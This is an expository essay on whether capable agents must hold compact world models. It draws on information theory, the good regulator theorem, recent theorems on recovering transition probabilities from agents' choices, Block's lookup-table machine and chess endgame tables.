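# Do capable agents need compressible world models?

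## World models, policies and what it means to compress them

In artificial intelligence, a world model is information inside an agent that predicts what will follow from an action in a given situation. A chess program that can work out the position after any legal move has one, as does a robot that predicts which room lies behind a door. Engineers have built successful agents both with and without explicit world models, and theorists disagree about whether the agents without explicit models lack a world model altogether. A second line of theory, from statistics and computer science, connects learning with compression, because a learner that has found a pattern in its data can describe the data more briefly than one that has not. Together, the two lines of theory suggest that a capable agent that learned its skills must have a compact model of its environment. Whether that is true depends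 a good deal on what "model" and "compact" mean.

### Agents, policies and environments

For example, a robot might have to move around a building of 100 rooms, arranged in a ten-by-ten grid with a door between every two neighbouring rooms. The robot can try to go north, south, east or west. A move through a door works 90% of the time; otherwise a wheel slips and the robot stays where it is. A move into the outer wall always fails. The robot's owner gives it a goal, such as reaching the north-east corner.

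The robot is an agent, a system that chooses actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, defines the other terms. An environment consists of states, actions and a transition function, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. In the building, the states are the 100 rooms, and for the action "north" the function gives a probability of 0.9 for moving to the next room up and 0.1 for staying in the present one. A policy is the rule that takes the goal and what has happened so far and returns an action. A world model is any approximation of the transition function whose error stays within a stated limit. If the true chance of a successful move is 0.90 and the robot's model gives 0.87, the error is 0.03.

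By this definition, a robot that knows exactly which room it is in does not yet have a world model, because it has a representation of the current state but also needs information about where each move leads. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the term is still ambiguous. Researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators and predictors of a system's dynamics, and some think even a policy implicitly contains a model. Zhu's own definition is broad enough to include a representation of the state alone. The narrower definition is more useful for asking what agents need, because hardly anyone doubts that a good agent must keep track of its current state.

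The robot could also run on a lookup table, a list that stores the right output for every input separately. With 100 possible positions and 100 possible destinations, the table for its policy has 10,000 entries, which any computer can hold. If every room also had a lamp, and what the robot should do depended on which lamps were on, the table would need entries for each of the 2^100 lamp patterns, about 1.3 × 10^30, which is more than any machine will ever store. Agents outside toy examples usually face this problem. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) points out that M yes-or-no features give 2^M states, so describing them one by one soon becomes impractical.

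### Measuring the length of a description

Entropy, the oldest of the standard measures, is the average number of bits per outcome that the best possible code needs to record data from a source. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is the sum of p × log₂(1/p). A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss. The robot's wheels slip one time in ten, which gives an entropy of about 0.47 bits per attempted move, so even the best code needs about 4,700 bits on average to record which of 10,000 moves worked.

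Entropy is a property of the source, so it does not distinguish between the individual strings a source produces. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fair coin that produces a run of ones. The run is exactly as probable as any particular jumbled sequence of the same length, although the jumble looks far more random. Kolmogorov complexity captures this difference by measuring the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string and then stops. A million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a tiny Kolmogorov complexity, and so do the first million digits of π, which look patternless to anyone who does not recognise them. The choice of programming language changes the figure by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. Two limitations of the measure cause problems later, since no program can compute it for every string,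 and it ignores running time, so a 200-bit program counts as short however long it takes to run.

Most long strings have no short description, which can be proved by counting. There are 2^n strings of n bits. Descriptions are also strings of bits, and fewer than 2^(n−10) strings are shorter than n − 10 bits. Each description picks out at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits, and fewer than one in a million has a description that saves more than twenty. This bound holds for any description language, whether the descriptions are Python programs or the weights of a neural network.

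The argument also applies to functions. A rule that assigns yes or no to each pattern of the 100 lamps has a table of 2^100 bits, and nearly all such tables are incompressible. If the laws of nature were a random choice from all the possible ones, almost certainly no agent could compress them. Any case for compact world models therefore assumes that the world is a rare exception, which counting alone cannot establish.

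Real data usually mix pattern with noise, so the useful measure is the two-part description length. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) explains it with a sender and a receiver. The sender first transmits a rule, then whatever else the receiver needs to recover the data exactly. The total is L(H) + log₂(1/P(x | H)) bits, where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the rule H and P(x | H) is the probability H assigns to the data x.

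The robot's record of 10,000 moves takes 10,000 bits if the sender writes 1 for each success and 0 for each slip. Stating the rule "moves work with probability 0.9" might take 100 bits, and the detail it leaves unexplained takes about 4,700 more, for a total near 4,800. A rule that also listed the position of each of the thousand or so slips would leave nothing unexplained, but each position takes more than 13 bits, so the total would pass 13,000. The principle of minimum description length is to choose the rule with the smallest total, which here is the one that treats the slips as noise. Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, a standard text from 2004, calls this two-part version "crude" and refines it. Yang and colleagues point out one of the difficulties, which is that the length of a neural network's description depends on how precisely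 the sender writes down its weights.

### What "compressible world model" can mean

The claim that world models are compressible may be about the environment, meaning that its transition function has a short description. A few sentences of English can replace the full table for the robot's building, which has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 probabilities. Boutilier and colleagues work through a more realistic case, an office robot that fetches coffee and mail. Its location, the tidiness of a laboratory and four yes-or-no features make 400 states, so the full table for one action, moving to the next room, has 160,000 entries. Moving changes only the robot's location, so 66 numbers are enough for a model that records only which features influence which. The saving shrinks as more features interact. If the robot also delivers coffee whenever it reaches the office with some, the model needs 118 numbers.

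The claim may instead be about the agent, meaning that its model is short compared with a list of all the situations it covers. Such a model can still be very large and complex. A table over the lamp patterns would fill more than 10^17 terabyte disks, each holding 8 × 10^12 bits. If an agent's model filled one disk and predicted correctly for every pattern, it would have compressed the table by a factor of more than 10^17.

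How compressible an environment is does not determine how compact a model of it will be. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing only against itself. The rules of the games and the learning algorithm are short, yet the trained networks are large. They also discuss Conway's Game of Life, in which a few lines of rules govern a grid of cells that switch on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power could run the rules forward. One with less power does better to learn about the recurring shapes that drift across the grid and collide, and a catalogue of those shapes and how they behave takes many more bits than the rules do. A model can also be much shorter than a complete description of its environment. Suppose that every room in the robot's building has a random pattern on its wallpaper. A complete description of the building is now very long, but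 the robot's model can stay short by leaving the wallpaper out.

The most demanding claim is that a short form exists that people can read. Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025), a proposal for making AI safer, defends a strong version of this claim. It argues that the shortest lossless description of the world would be a well-organised hierarchy of concepts, because information shared by several parts would appear only once. Ruthenis concludes that a powerful enough compressor working in a language such as Python would produce something a person could study like a large codebase. This argument relies on assumptions about the universe as well as about compression. In programming, however, the shortest version of a program is often the hardest to follow.

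Readable world models already exist on a small scale. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of video-game-like puzzles on a 64 × 64 grid of colours. They come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) let language models write their hypotheses about a game as a Python program, with functions that set up the starting state, apply an action, draw the resulting grid and recognise a win or a loss. A person can read the program, and the agent can test it against past moves and plan with it. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) prompted an agent to replace special cases in its program with shared rules, as a practical stand-in for a shorter description. Agents with these prompts scored higher in three of four settings.

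These results show that some environments have readable models and that current systems can write them. They are weaker evidence that agents need such models. In the first round of the Tycho experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79 out of 100 without a written model and 88 when it could ask a helper to build one. With the newer GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 among the players, every arrangement averaged above 98, including the one with no written model. The games were also certain to have short descriptions, because people designed them around rules that other people could discover.

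Even when a world model is short, the best policy may be long or hard to compute. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, build environments around hard logic puzzles. A small circuit can compute what each action does, but choosing the best action amounts to solving the puzzle, which is NP-complete. No fast general method for solving such problems is known, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) shows that, given standard conjectures in complexity theory, some environments with compact descriptions have no compact optimal policy.

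### Whether a learner can find the short description

Most of the agents discussed here are neural networks. A neural network is a function that turns an input into an output by repeatedly multiplying, adding and applying a simple nonlinear function, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights. The training program shows the network examples, measures its error, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Repeating this step many times is called gradient descent.

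Low error on the training examples matters only as a means to generalisation, which is doing well on inputs the network never saw in training. Yang and colleagues note that why large networks generalise is a long-standing puzzle, because they have enough capacity to memorise their training sets, and a network that had only memorised would be useless on anything new. One popular answer is that training tends to settle on a short rule behind the examples. This requires that a short rule exists, that a learner with limited computing time can find it from the examples, and that gradient descent in particular can reach it. An environment can meet one of these conditions but not the next.

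Suppose the robot's building has a vault, and the pattern of the 100 lamps determines whether the vault door opens. The robot sees many patterns and whether the door opened for each, and has to predict whether it will open for new ones. The table gives four ways the builder might have wired the door.

| The door opens according to | Shortest description | Can an efficient program find it from examples? | Can gradient descent find it? |
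|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the first lamp | One line | Yes | Yes |
| The parity of a hidden half of the lamps (open if an odd number of those 50 are on) | About 96 bits to name the 50 lamps, plus a line | Yes, from slightly more than 100 examples | No, with ordinary networks and any realistic amount of training |
| A pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key | 128 bits for the key, plus a short program | No, if the cryptography is sound | No |
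| A random table of 2^100 entries | Almost certainly about 2^100 bits | No, it can only store the entries it has seen | No, for the same reason |

Only the random table is incompressible in Kolmogorov's sense. In the parity case, school algebra can find the hidden set, since each example gives one equation about which lamps belong to it, and a computer solves a hundred such equations in a fraction of a second. Gradient descent fails on the same examples because small changes to the weights reveal almost nothing about which lamps matter. With the pseudorandom function, a few hundred responses would almost certainly rule out every key but the right one, but all known ways of finding that key take an impossibly long search. Without the key, the door's behaviour looks random to any efficient observer.

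Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data. They mention in a footnote that one could restrict the observer further to models that a given training procedure can reach with a given network. Parity is an example of how much this restriction could matter.

### The main argument

With these terms in place, the case for compact world models runs as follows.

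1. An agent that achieves a broad range of goals in an environment must have a world model of that environment.
2. A world model that covers far more situations than the agent saw in training, or could store one by one, must have a short description.
3. Trained neural networks find short descriptions where they exist.

Therefore capable trained agents hold compact world models.

Richens and colleagues prove a version of the opening premise for agents whose success rate never falls too far below the best achievable. The premise about coverage relies on the lamp example, since a table with 2^100 entries is far larger than anything that fits inside a physical machine. The claim about trained networks takes the popular explanation of why they generalise and makes it a general rule. Yang and colleagues describe the use of such simplicity arguments for large networks as debated.

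The conclusion is about compact models, and a further claim is needed to show that they would also be readable. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay on AI alignment, predicts that the world models of advanced AI systems will converge on a separate module, built from consistently formatted parts that stand for concepts people recognise. If that is right, researchers could read what a system represents as true about the world without first having to understand its goals or how it reasons, and the essay argues that this would be enough to align it.

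## Whether competence requires a model of the environment

The argument's first premise, that an agent which achieves many goals must have a world model, is older than modern AI. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded from a theorem that a controller needs a model, which engineers had until then treated as optional. The theorem proves much less than that. Later theorems come closer to the premise, but they assume more about what the agent can do.

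### The good regulator theorem

A regulator responds to disturbances to keep some outcome steady. The usual example, which *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* also uses, is a thermostat that measures changes in the outside temperature and responds to them. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if the outcome has low entropy. A perfect thermostat therefore keeps the room at a constant temperature whatever the weather, and any constant temperature counts as success.

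Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the most successful regulators respond to each disturbance with a single fixed action. Suppose that on cold days a thermostat sometimes picks high heat and sometimes low. If the two settings lead to different room temperatures, always using one of them would make the outcome more predictable. If they lead to the same temperature, the variation serves no purpose, and a simpler regulator would do without it. The simplest regulator therefore follows a rule that assigns one setting to each kind of weather, and Conant and Ashby call this rule a model.

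The blog post *good regulator theorem* (2021) points out that researchers in reinforcement learning call a rule of this kind a policy, and that the result is "almost trivial". The rule need not depend on the weather. If a deep cellar stays at 12 degrees all year without heating, a thermostat that always keeps the heater off is as successful and as simple as a regulator can be. It satisfies the theorem but contains no information about the weather. Richens and colleagues also object that the supposed model could be a constant function. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) calls the title and summary of the 1970 paper perhaps the most misleading of any mathematics paper. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that the definition of a model is too permissive for the theorem to be evidence that agents need one.

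Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the good regulator theorem that covers every good regulator, not only the simplest ones. They do this by changing what it means to have a model. An agent has one if an observer can attribute beliefs to it that change over time as a consistent reasoner's would.

Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when its heater is on and cools at the same rate when the heater is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 24 degrees and on again at 20. Once this cycle is running, the room is between 20 and 23 degrees whenever the heater is on, and between 21 and 24 whenever it is off. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 20 and 23 degrees. A reading of 22 would justify a more exact belief, but the thermostat stores only "on" or "off", and the definition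 allows an agent to forget. Virgo and colleagues prove that an interpretation of this kind exists for any deterministic agent that can keep its situation acceptable indefinitely from some starting point.

The theorem of Virgo and colleagues also applies to a doorstop, which counts as a good regulator because it keeps a door open. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one unchanging belief to it. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call such a model trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change with each clue and would reflect real knowledge of the case. Since the theorem holds for both, satisfying it is no evidence that an agent can predict anything.

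### Reading a probability off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues avoid trivial models by requiring the agent to do well at many different goals. They recover the environment's transition function from the agent's behaviour, so a constant rule no longer qualifies as a model.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change, and that an agent can get from any state to any other. The agent can see which state it is in, and it never chooses at random. The robot's 100-room building meets the conditions on the environment. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "eventually reach the storeroom, then go north and arrive in the corridor", and its depth n is the number of steps. A goal can also offer alternatives, and completing any one of them counts as success. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success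 must be at least (1 − d) times the best achievable, where d is the failure rate. If the best possible robot completes an errand 80% of the time and d is 0.1, this robot must complete it at least 72% of the time.

The proof offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a researcher wants to know how reliable a certain north door is, and can learn about it only by giving the robot goals and watching what it does. She gives it a goal with two alternatives:

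- Start by moving north. Then try the door ten times, returning after each try, and get through at most k times.
- Start by moving south. Then try the door ten times, returning after each try, and get through more than k times.

The robot's first move commits it to one alternative. After that it cannot improve its odds, because the number of successes depends only on the door. The robot can always return, since every room is reachable and the goal has no deadline.

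If the door works 90% of the time, the chance of more than eight successes in ten tries is 74%, and the chance of more than nine is 35%. A perfect robot therefore starts by going south for every k up to 8, and north when k is 9 or 10. The researcher sees it switch at 9 and estimates that the door works nine times out of ten. If the door worked half the time, the robot would switch at 5.

An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong point, but only where the worse alternative is not much worse. With d = 0.5, it could bet on ten successes out of ten, because the 35% chance of winning that bet is more than half the 65% chance of winning the alternative. The researcher would then estimate that the door always works. With d = 0.1, the same bet would break the limit.

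Each try takes two steps, one to reach the room and take the action and one to arrive in the right place, and the opening move adds one more. Ten tries therefore make a goal of depth 21. For a transition with true probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

| Goal depth n | Number of tries | Largest possible error for P = 0.5 and d = 0.1 |
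|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.02 |

For the robot's doors, where P is 0.9, a depth of about 225 brings the error below 0.03. For any failure rate below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 1,001 has an error of at most 0.07. The limit is about the same for an agent that achieves nine-tenths of the best possible rate at depth 101, so performing poorly on long tasks can require as much knowledge as performing well on shorter ones.

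Giving an agent these goals is close to asking it for the probability directly. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) call this class of goals unnatural and note that succeeding at it is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. Their proof requires competence at only a small set of goals, and they expect many other sets would work. They also describe a more ordinary task of the same kind, in which a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or find an engineer. The better choice depends on how likely the repair is to fail, so a robot that chooses well across many such cases must have some information about those chances. It is less obvious that ordinary tasks would reveal every transition probability in the environment.

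### Immediate goals and rare events

Agents need world models for goals that take several steps, but not for immediate goals. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for every goal it must achieve with its very next move, and prove that its policy puts no limit on any transition probability. A robot that has to reach the room to the north in one move only needs to know that "north" is its best option, and it would choose "north" whether the door worked 90% of the time or 5%. Its choices do not even show that the door ever works, because if all four actions had the same effect, every choice would be optimal whatever that effect was.

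Rare events are a weaker exception. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the error at depth 101 with d = 0.1 can be as large as 0.015, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent may act as if the event never happens. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) similarly describes general agents as needing accurate information about the transitions that decide whether a task succeeds, while their information about other transitions can be vague.

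Richens and colleagues also tested agents that break the theorem's assumptions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random movement through it, with longer records for some agents than others. Every agent failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. A simplified version of the recovery procedure still reconstructed the transition function with a low average error. The error fell at about the theorem's rate as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging for applying the theorem to real agents, which are usually very good at some tasks and very bad at others, although they work in environments much more complex than one with 20 states.

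### Randomised agents, hidden states and average performance

Many trained agents choose at random between actions, and few can observe the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For randomised agents, the failure rate must be below one half, because a robot that tossed a coin to choose its opening move would achieve at least half the best possible success rate on every bet, yet its choices would give no information about the door. Below one half, the error still shrinks as the goals get deeper, but the limit is looser. With P = 0.5, d = 0.1 and 50 tries, it is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for a deterministic agent.

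Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. The robot can bet either that a door will work r times in a row or that it will fail on a single try. If the door works 90% of the time, the probability of 21 successes in a row is 10.9% and of 22 is 9.8%, while the probability of a single failure is 10%. An optimal robot therefore bets on the successes up to r = 21 and on the failure from r = 22. The point at which it switches implies that the door's reliability is between 0.897 and 0.901.

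The extension to hidden states is less impressive than it sounds. It applies even to a robot for which all 100 rooms look alike. Cifuentes calls this "somewhat counterintuitive" and explains that the goals refer to the true rooms, whether or not the robot can recognise them. After its opening move, the robot can do no better than wander at random until it has happened to try the door often enough, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out. It only needs to know which bet to take. If the goals referred to what the robot sees, a robot that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the building. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false, since wandering would no longer be the best strategy.

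Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, limits the agent's average loss across goals instead of its loss on every goal. The proof again turns predictions into bets. If an outcome has an 80% chance, betting against it cuts the chance of success from 80% to 20%, a loss of three-quarters. An agent that loses only 5% on average over bets like this one can bet wrongly at most one time in fifteen. From this Nayebi derives a limit on the average error over all transitions, for both randomised and deterministic agents. This proves the kind of pattern that Richens and colleagues found in their 20-state experiment. For the version with hidden states, Nayebi has to exclude sets of tests in which the same answer is nearly always right, because an agent that always gave that answer would do well without predicting anything, as the cellar thermostat does.

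When states are hidden, Nayebi's tests are about future observations, and they show that the agent needs a certain kind of memory. Suppose a robot can be in either of two rooms that look identical, but the north door works 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. The robot could tell them apart by remembering how it got there. If its memory is the same in both rooms, it must make the same bet about the door in both, and it loses at least 44% of the success it could have had, averaged over the two rooms. An agent that loses less than this must remember which room it is in. More generally, a capable agent's memory must differ between any two histories that require opposite and confident predictions, as long as such cases come up often enough to matter.

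Less can be inferred from an agent's bets when it sees only part of the environment. A single bet shows only whether a probability is above or below one half, and Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities but the same optimal bets. Estimating the probabilities requires the agent to also choose between the bet and each of several lotteries with different known chances of winning. With ten such lotteries and an average loss of 1%, the typical error in the estimates is at most 0.15.

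None of these methods can fully reveal what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. For example, a robot might face two buttons and a lamp that comes on half the time whichever button it presses. In one building, the lamp comes on whenever a hidden coin lands heads, regardless of the button. In another, the first button lights the lamp if the coin lands heads, and the second lights it if the coin lands tails. If the robot presses the first button and the lamp comes on, it would also have come on with the second button in one building but not in the other. Yet both buildings have the same transition probabilities and the same best policies. Nayebi uses an example with this structure to prove that perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities does not, in general, determine what would have happened after a different action.

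Adapting to a changed environment can also require knowledge that achieving goals in the original one does not. Richens and colleagues consider a state with two parts, one of which causes the other within the same time step, such as a lamp that drives a fan. One usually cannot tell from the transition function which part drives the other. A robot can achieve any goal in the building without knowing this, but it would need to know in order to keep working after someone cut the wire.

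### How much a single goal requires

Harwood and colleagues study an agent that is optimal for only one objective. The agent collects rewards over time for being in certain states, and the only condition is that the reward is not the same in every state. The agent sees the full state, has no memory and does not choose at random. The theorem measures how much someone who knew nothing about the environment would learn about it from the agent's policy.

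In an environment with n states and m actions, knowing the best policy gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. (Here n is the number of states, not the depth of a goal.) There are m^n possible policies, since the agent picks one of m actions in each of n states. Harwood and colleagues represent complete ignorance by treating all possible transition functions as equally likely. They show that almost every environment has a single best policy and that each policy is best in an equal share of the environments. The shares are equal because any environment where one policy is best can be turned into one where a second policy is best. In every state where the two policies choose different actions, the effects of those two actions are swapped. The second policy now does exactly what the first did before, so it is best in the new environment. This swap matches the environments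 where the first policy is best with those where the second is best, and it preserves the size of the set, so the two sets are equally large. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments to a fraction 1/m^n of the original set, which amounts to n log₂ m bits.

With 1,000 states and 4 actions, an optimal policy carries 2,000 bits of information about the environment. The environment has 1,000 × 4 × 999, or about four million, transition probabilities that can vary independently, so the policy carries one bit for every 2,000 of them. Most of the environment's details don't affect which policy is best. The contrast with Richens and colleagues shows that the conclusion depends heavily on the phrase "a broad range of goals" in the premise. An agent can be perfect at one task while lacking nearly all of the information about its environment, but it must have nearly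 all of that information to be even competent at enough long tasks.

### Information in a policy and a model in an agent

The theorems are all about what an outsider could infer from an agent's choices. The agent need not store or use that information itself, just as a tree does not use the information about past rainfall contained in its rings.

The same is true of some agents that satisfy the theorem. A lookup table could hold the robot's opening move for each bet on each transition. The building has 40,000 transition probabilities and ten tries allow 11 values of k, so the table would have 440,000 entries. A second, small table could tell the robot how to get from any room to any other. The robot would pass every ten-try bet, and a researcher could recover its transition function to the accuracy of the bound, even though nothing in the robot would calculate what happens next. Such an agent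 would be consistent with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour does not need explicit internal models.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved the existence of a model encoded in the policy and "not its specific use", such as planning, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Harwood and colleagues likewise make no claim about the form an internal model takes. If a world model is information in the agent that predicts what follows from an action, Richens and colleagues have shown that competence requires one for the agents and environments they describe. Their proof does not establish that competence requires a part of the agent that produces predictions and helps to choose actions. The best evidence for a world model in that stricter sense comes from looking inside trained networks.

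Thobani's complaint about permissive definitions only partly applies to the newer theorems. Conant and Ashby called the agent's policy a model. Richens and colleagues use the agent's choices to recover close estimates of the environment's true probabilities, which the agent could not reliably reveal unless it had the information in some form. Their result also differs from older theorems in decision theory, which show that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it had certain beliefs and desires. An analyst may be able to fit beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts at random, and this does not show that the agent knows anything.

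The recovery procedure can also miss knowledge that an agent has. An agent might know its environment in detail but plan so poorly that it fails the bets, and its policy would then not reveal what it knows.

### Why none of this makes the model short

Even if a capable agent must hold an accurate model of its environment, none of these theorems shows that the model has a short description, which the argument for compact world models also requires.

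The result of Harwood and colleagues shows this most clearly. Under their assumption of complete ignorance, each of the 4^1,000 policies is equally likely to be the best one. A table of the policy takes 2,000 bits, two for each state, and the policy carries exactly that much information about the environment. By the counting argument, nearly all such tables are incompressible, so in a typical environment of this kind an optimal agent has to store the entire table or something just as long. The robot's building is different because "north" means the same thing in every room, so one rule can replace many entries. If someone rewired the robot's controls at random in each room separately, the short rule would no longer work and the robot would need to remember 100 different wirings.

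The theorem of Richens and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion for agents with many goals. For example, a maze could have 100 rooms, each with four one-way doors that always work. The builder chooses each door's destination at random, subject only to every room being reachable from every other. Listing the destinations takes about 2,650 bits, and nearly all such mazes have no description much shorter than the list. When a transition is certain or impossible, the error bound is zero, so any agent that satisfies the theorem's assumptions in this maze must contain the full list. Their experiment used a similar random environment, with few possible transitions from each state but otherwise no pattern for an agent to find.

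The theorem limits how far a capable agent can be compressed. A single short algorithm turns any sufficiently competent policy into a transition function, so a description of the agent, together with that algorithm, is also a description of a model of its environment. The agent therefore cannot be much simpler than the simplest such model that is accurate to within the error bound. This minimum on the agent's complexity does not support the case for compact world models, which requires a maximum.

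Where simplicity appears in this literature, theorists have assumed it rather than proved that competence requires it. Conant and Ashby restrict their theorem to regulators with no unnecessary complexity. Nayebi proves that two capable agents will have equivalent memories, but only if neither remembers any distinction that its tasks do not require. Good performance does not guarantee this condition, since a robot that also memorised irrelevant details, such as the wallpaper in every room, would perform just as well.

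## Whether competence requires compression

The theorems about capable agents do not rule out a robot that looks up every action in a table. The coverage premise, that a model of enough situations must have a short description, is meant to rule it out. This premise combines a claim about storage with a claim about learning, and both are largely right if "short" means short compared with the table.

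### A machine that converses from a list

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour and keeps the ones in which one side's replies are all sensible. To give the machine a definite personality, they might write down what one person, such as an Aunt Bertha, would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. When the judge replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

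The machine gives a sensible answer to anything the judge types, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just a capacity to behave in certain ways. His example also shows that good behaviour, however extensive, does not logically imply a compact mechanism. The same point applies outside conversation. If a robot's sensors can register only finitely many readings, the robot could experience only finitely many histories in an hour, and programmers could in principle list an action for each.

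The lists would be absurdly long. A conversation of 1,000 characters, using 26 letters and a space, could be any of 27^1,000 texts, or about 10^1431, while the visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Most of those texts are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still too many to list. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10^1500 conversations. He replies that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible.

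Even if someone built the machine, it would not show that sensible conversation is incompressible, because the machine could be storing a compressible policy in uncompressed form. Block allows the programmers to work out Aunt Bertha's replies from a psychological theory of her. A program containing that theory could then print the entire list by applying the theory to every possible conversation, so the list's Kolmogorov complexity would be hardly greater than the theory's.

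### Why a physical machine cannot be such a table

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that the lookup-table machine is logically possible and calculates how long a test would have to be to rule it out in practice. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so there are about 2^n plausible texts of n characters. A machine with S bits of storage cannot hold a reply to each of them once n is greater than log₂ S. Shieber limits the storage of the whole universe to 10^200 bits by assuming one bit in each of the smallest volumes that quantum theory allows and rounding up by 16 orders of magnitude. Since log₂ 10^200 is about 670, a conversation of 670 characters, or less than a minute of speech, is too long for any table. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the limit would still be only about 4,000 characters. For a one-terabyte disk, it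 is 43 characters, or about nine words.

Block suggested that an enormous table might fit inside a head if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible. Shieber replies with a principle from quantum gravity research: a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, however finely matter divides. This principle lowers the limit for the universe to about 10^120 bits.

A judge can try only a few conversations, and a table could easily contain those few, so the argument requires the judge to choose unpredictably. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations. Shieber shows that its chance of doing so in more than three-quarters of k randomly selected ones is below e^(−k/16), which for k = 1,000 is about one in 10^27. A machine that passes can therefore almost certainly handle at least half of the possible conversations, and a table covering even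 half of them would be impossibly long. This reasoning fails if the judge keeps to subjects that the programmers foresaw. Shieber compares that case to a "cooked demo", which impresses an audience that can't tell someone picked the questions to suit the machine.

The calculation excludes a pure lookup table, but a machine could still rely heavily on storage. Block proposes a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with simple tricks, like those of an early chatbot that built its replies from keywords in the user's last message. Such a machine might do as well as a person who was bored or distracted. But a trick that produces replies to millions of different messages is a compressed rule, if a crude one. The hybrid is therefore a counterexample to the idea that conversation requires deep understanding, but not to the premise about coverage.

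Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, considers how the resources a conversational program needs grow with the length of the conversation. A finite table of replies could handle conversations of any fixed length, so conversation cannot be beyond computers in general. A sceptic has to claim that every successful program would need exponentially growing time, memory or code, which would make the giant table more or less the best possible program. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this claim and little hope of proving it even if it were true. Language models have since provided strong evidence against it, because they converse at length on almost any subject using weights that fit on ordinary disks.

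Aaronson also discusses a bolder inference that other philosophers have drawn from the same arithmetic. They argue that a program that converses well despite being small and fast must contain representations of abstract concepts and an ability to reason, because nothing else could explain its efficiency. He finds this extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. This inference matters most for world models, but the arithmetic doesn't establish it, because compactness rules out a lookup table without showing what mechanism the program uses instead.

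### Chess endgames

Tables produce perfect play when there are few enough situations to list. Chess programmers have computed the correct result of every position with at most seven pieces, including the kings, except those where castling is still possible. The computation works backwards from checkmate. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a checkmate or another position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a win for the opponent. It repeats these steps until no new position qualifies, and the remaining positions are draws. A program with the finished tables needs no strategic knowledge, because it can look up the result of each legal move and choose the best.

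Chess has more than 400 trillion positions with seven or fewer pieces, and the most widely used tables of them take up a little under 20 terabytes. Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by roughly a hundred, and programmers have completed only some of the tables for eight pieces. A game begins with 32 pieces, and chess has something like 10^44 legal positions in all. Even at one bit per position, a complete table would fill about 10^31 one-terabyte disks. Programs that play whole games instead use search and a neural network, and they run on a phone. They beat every human player, though nobody can guarantee that their moves are perfect.

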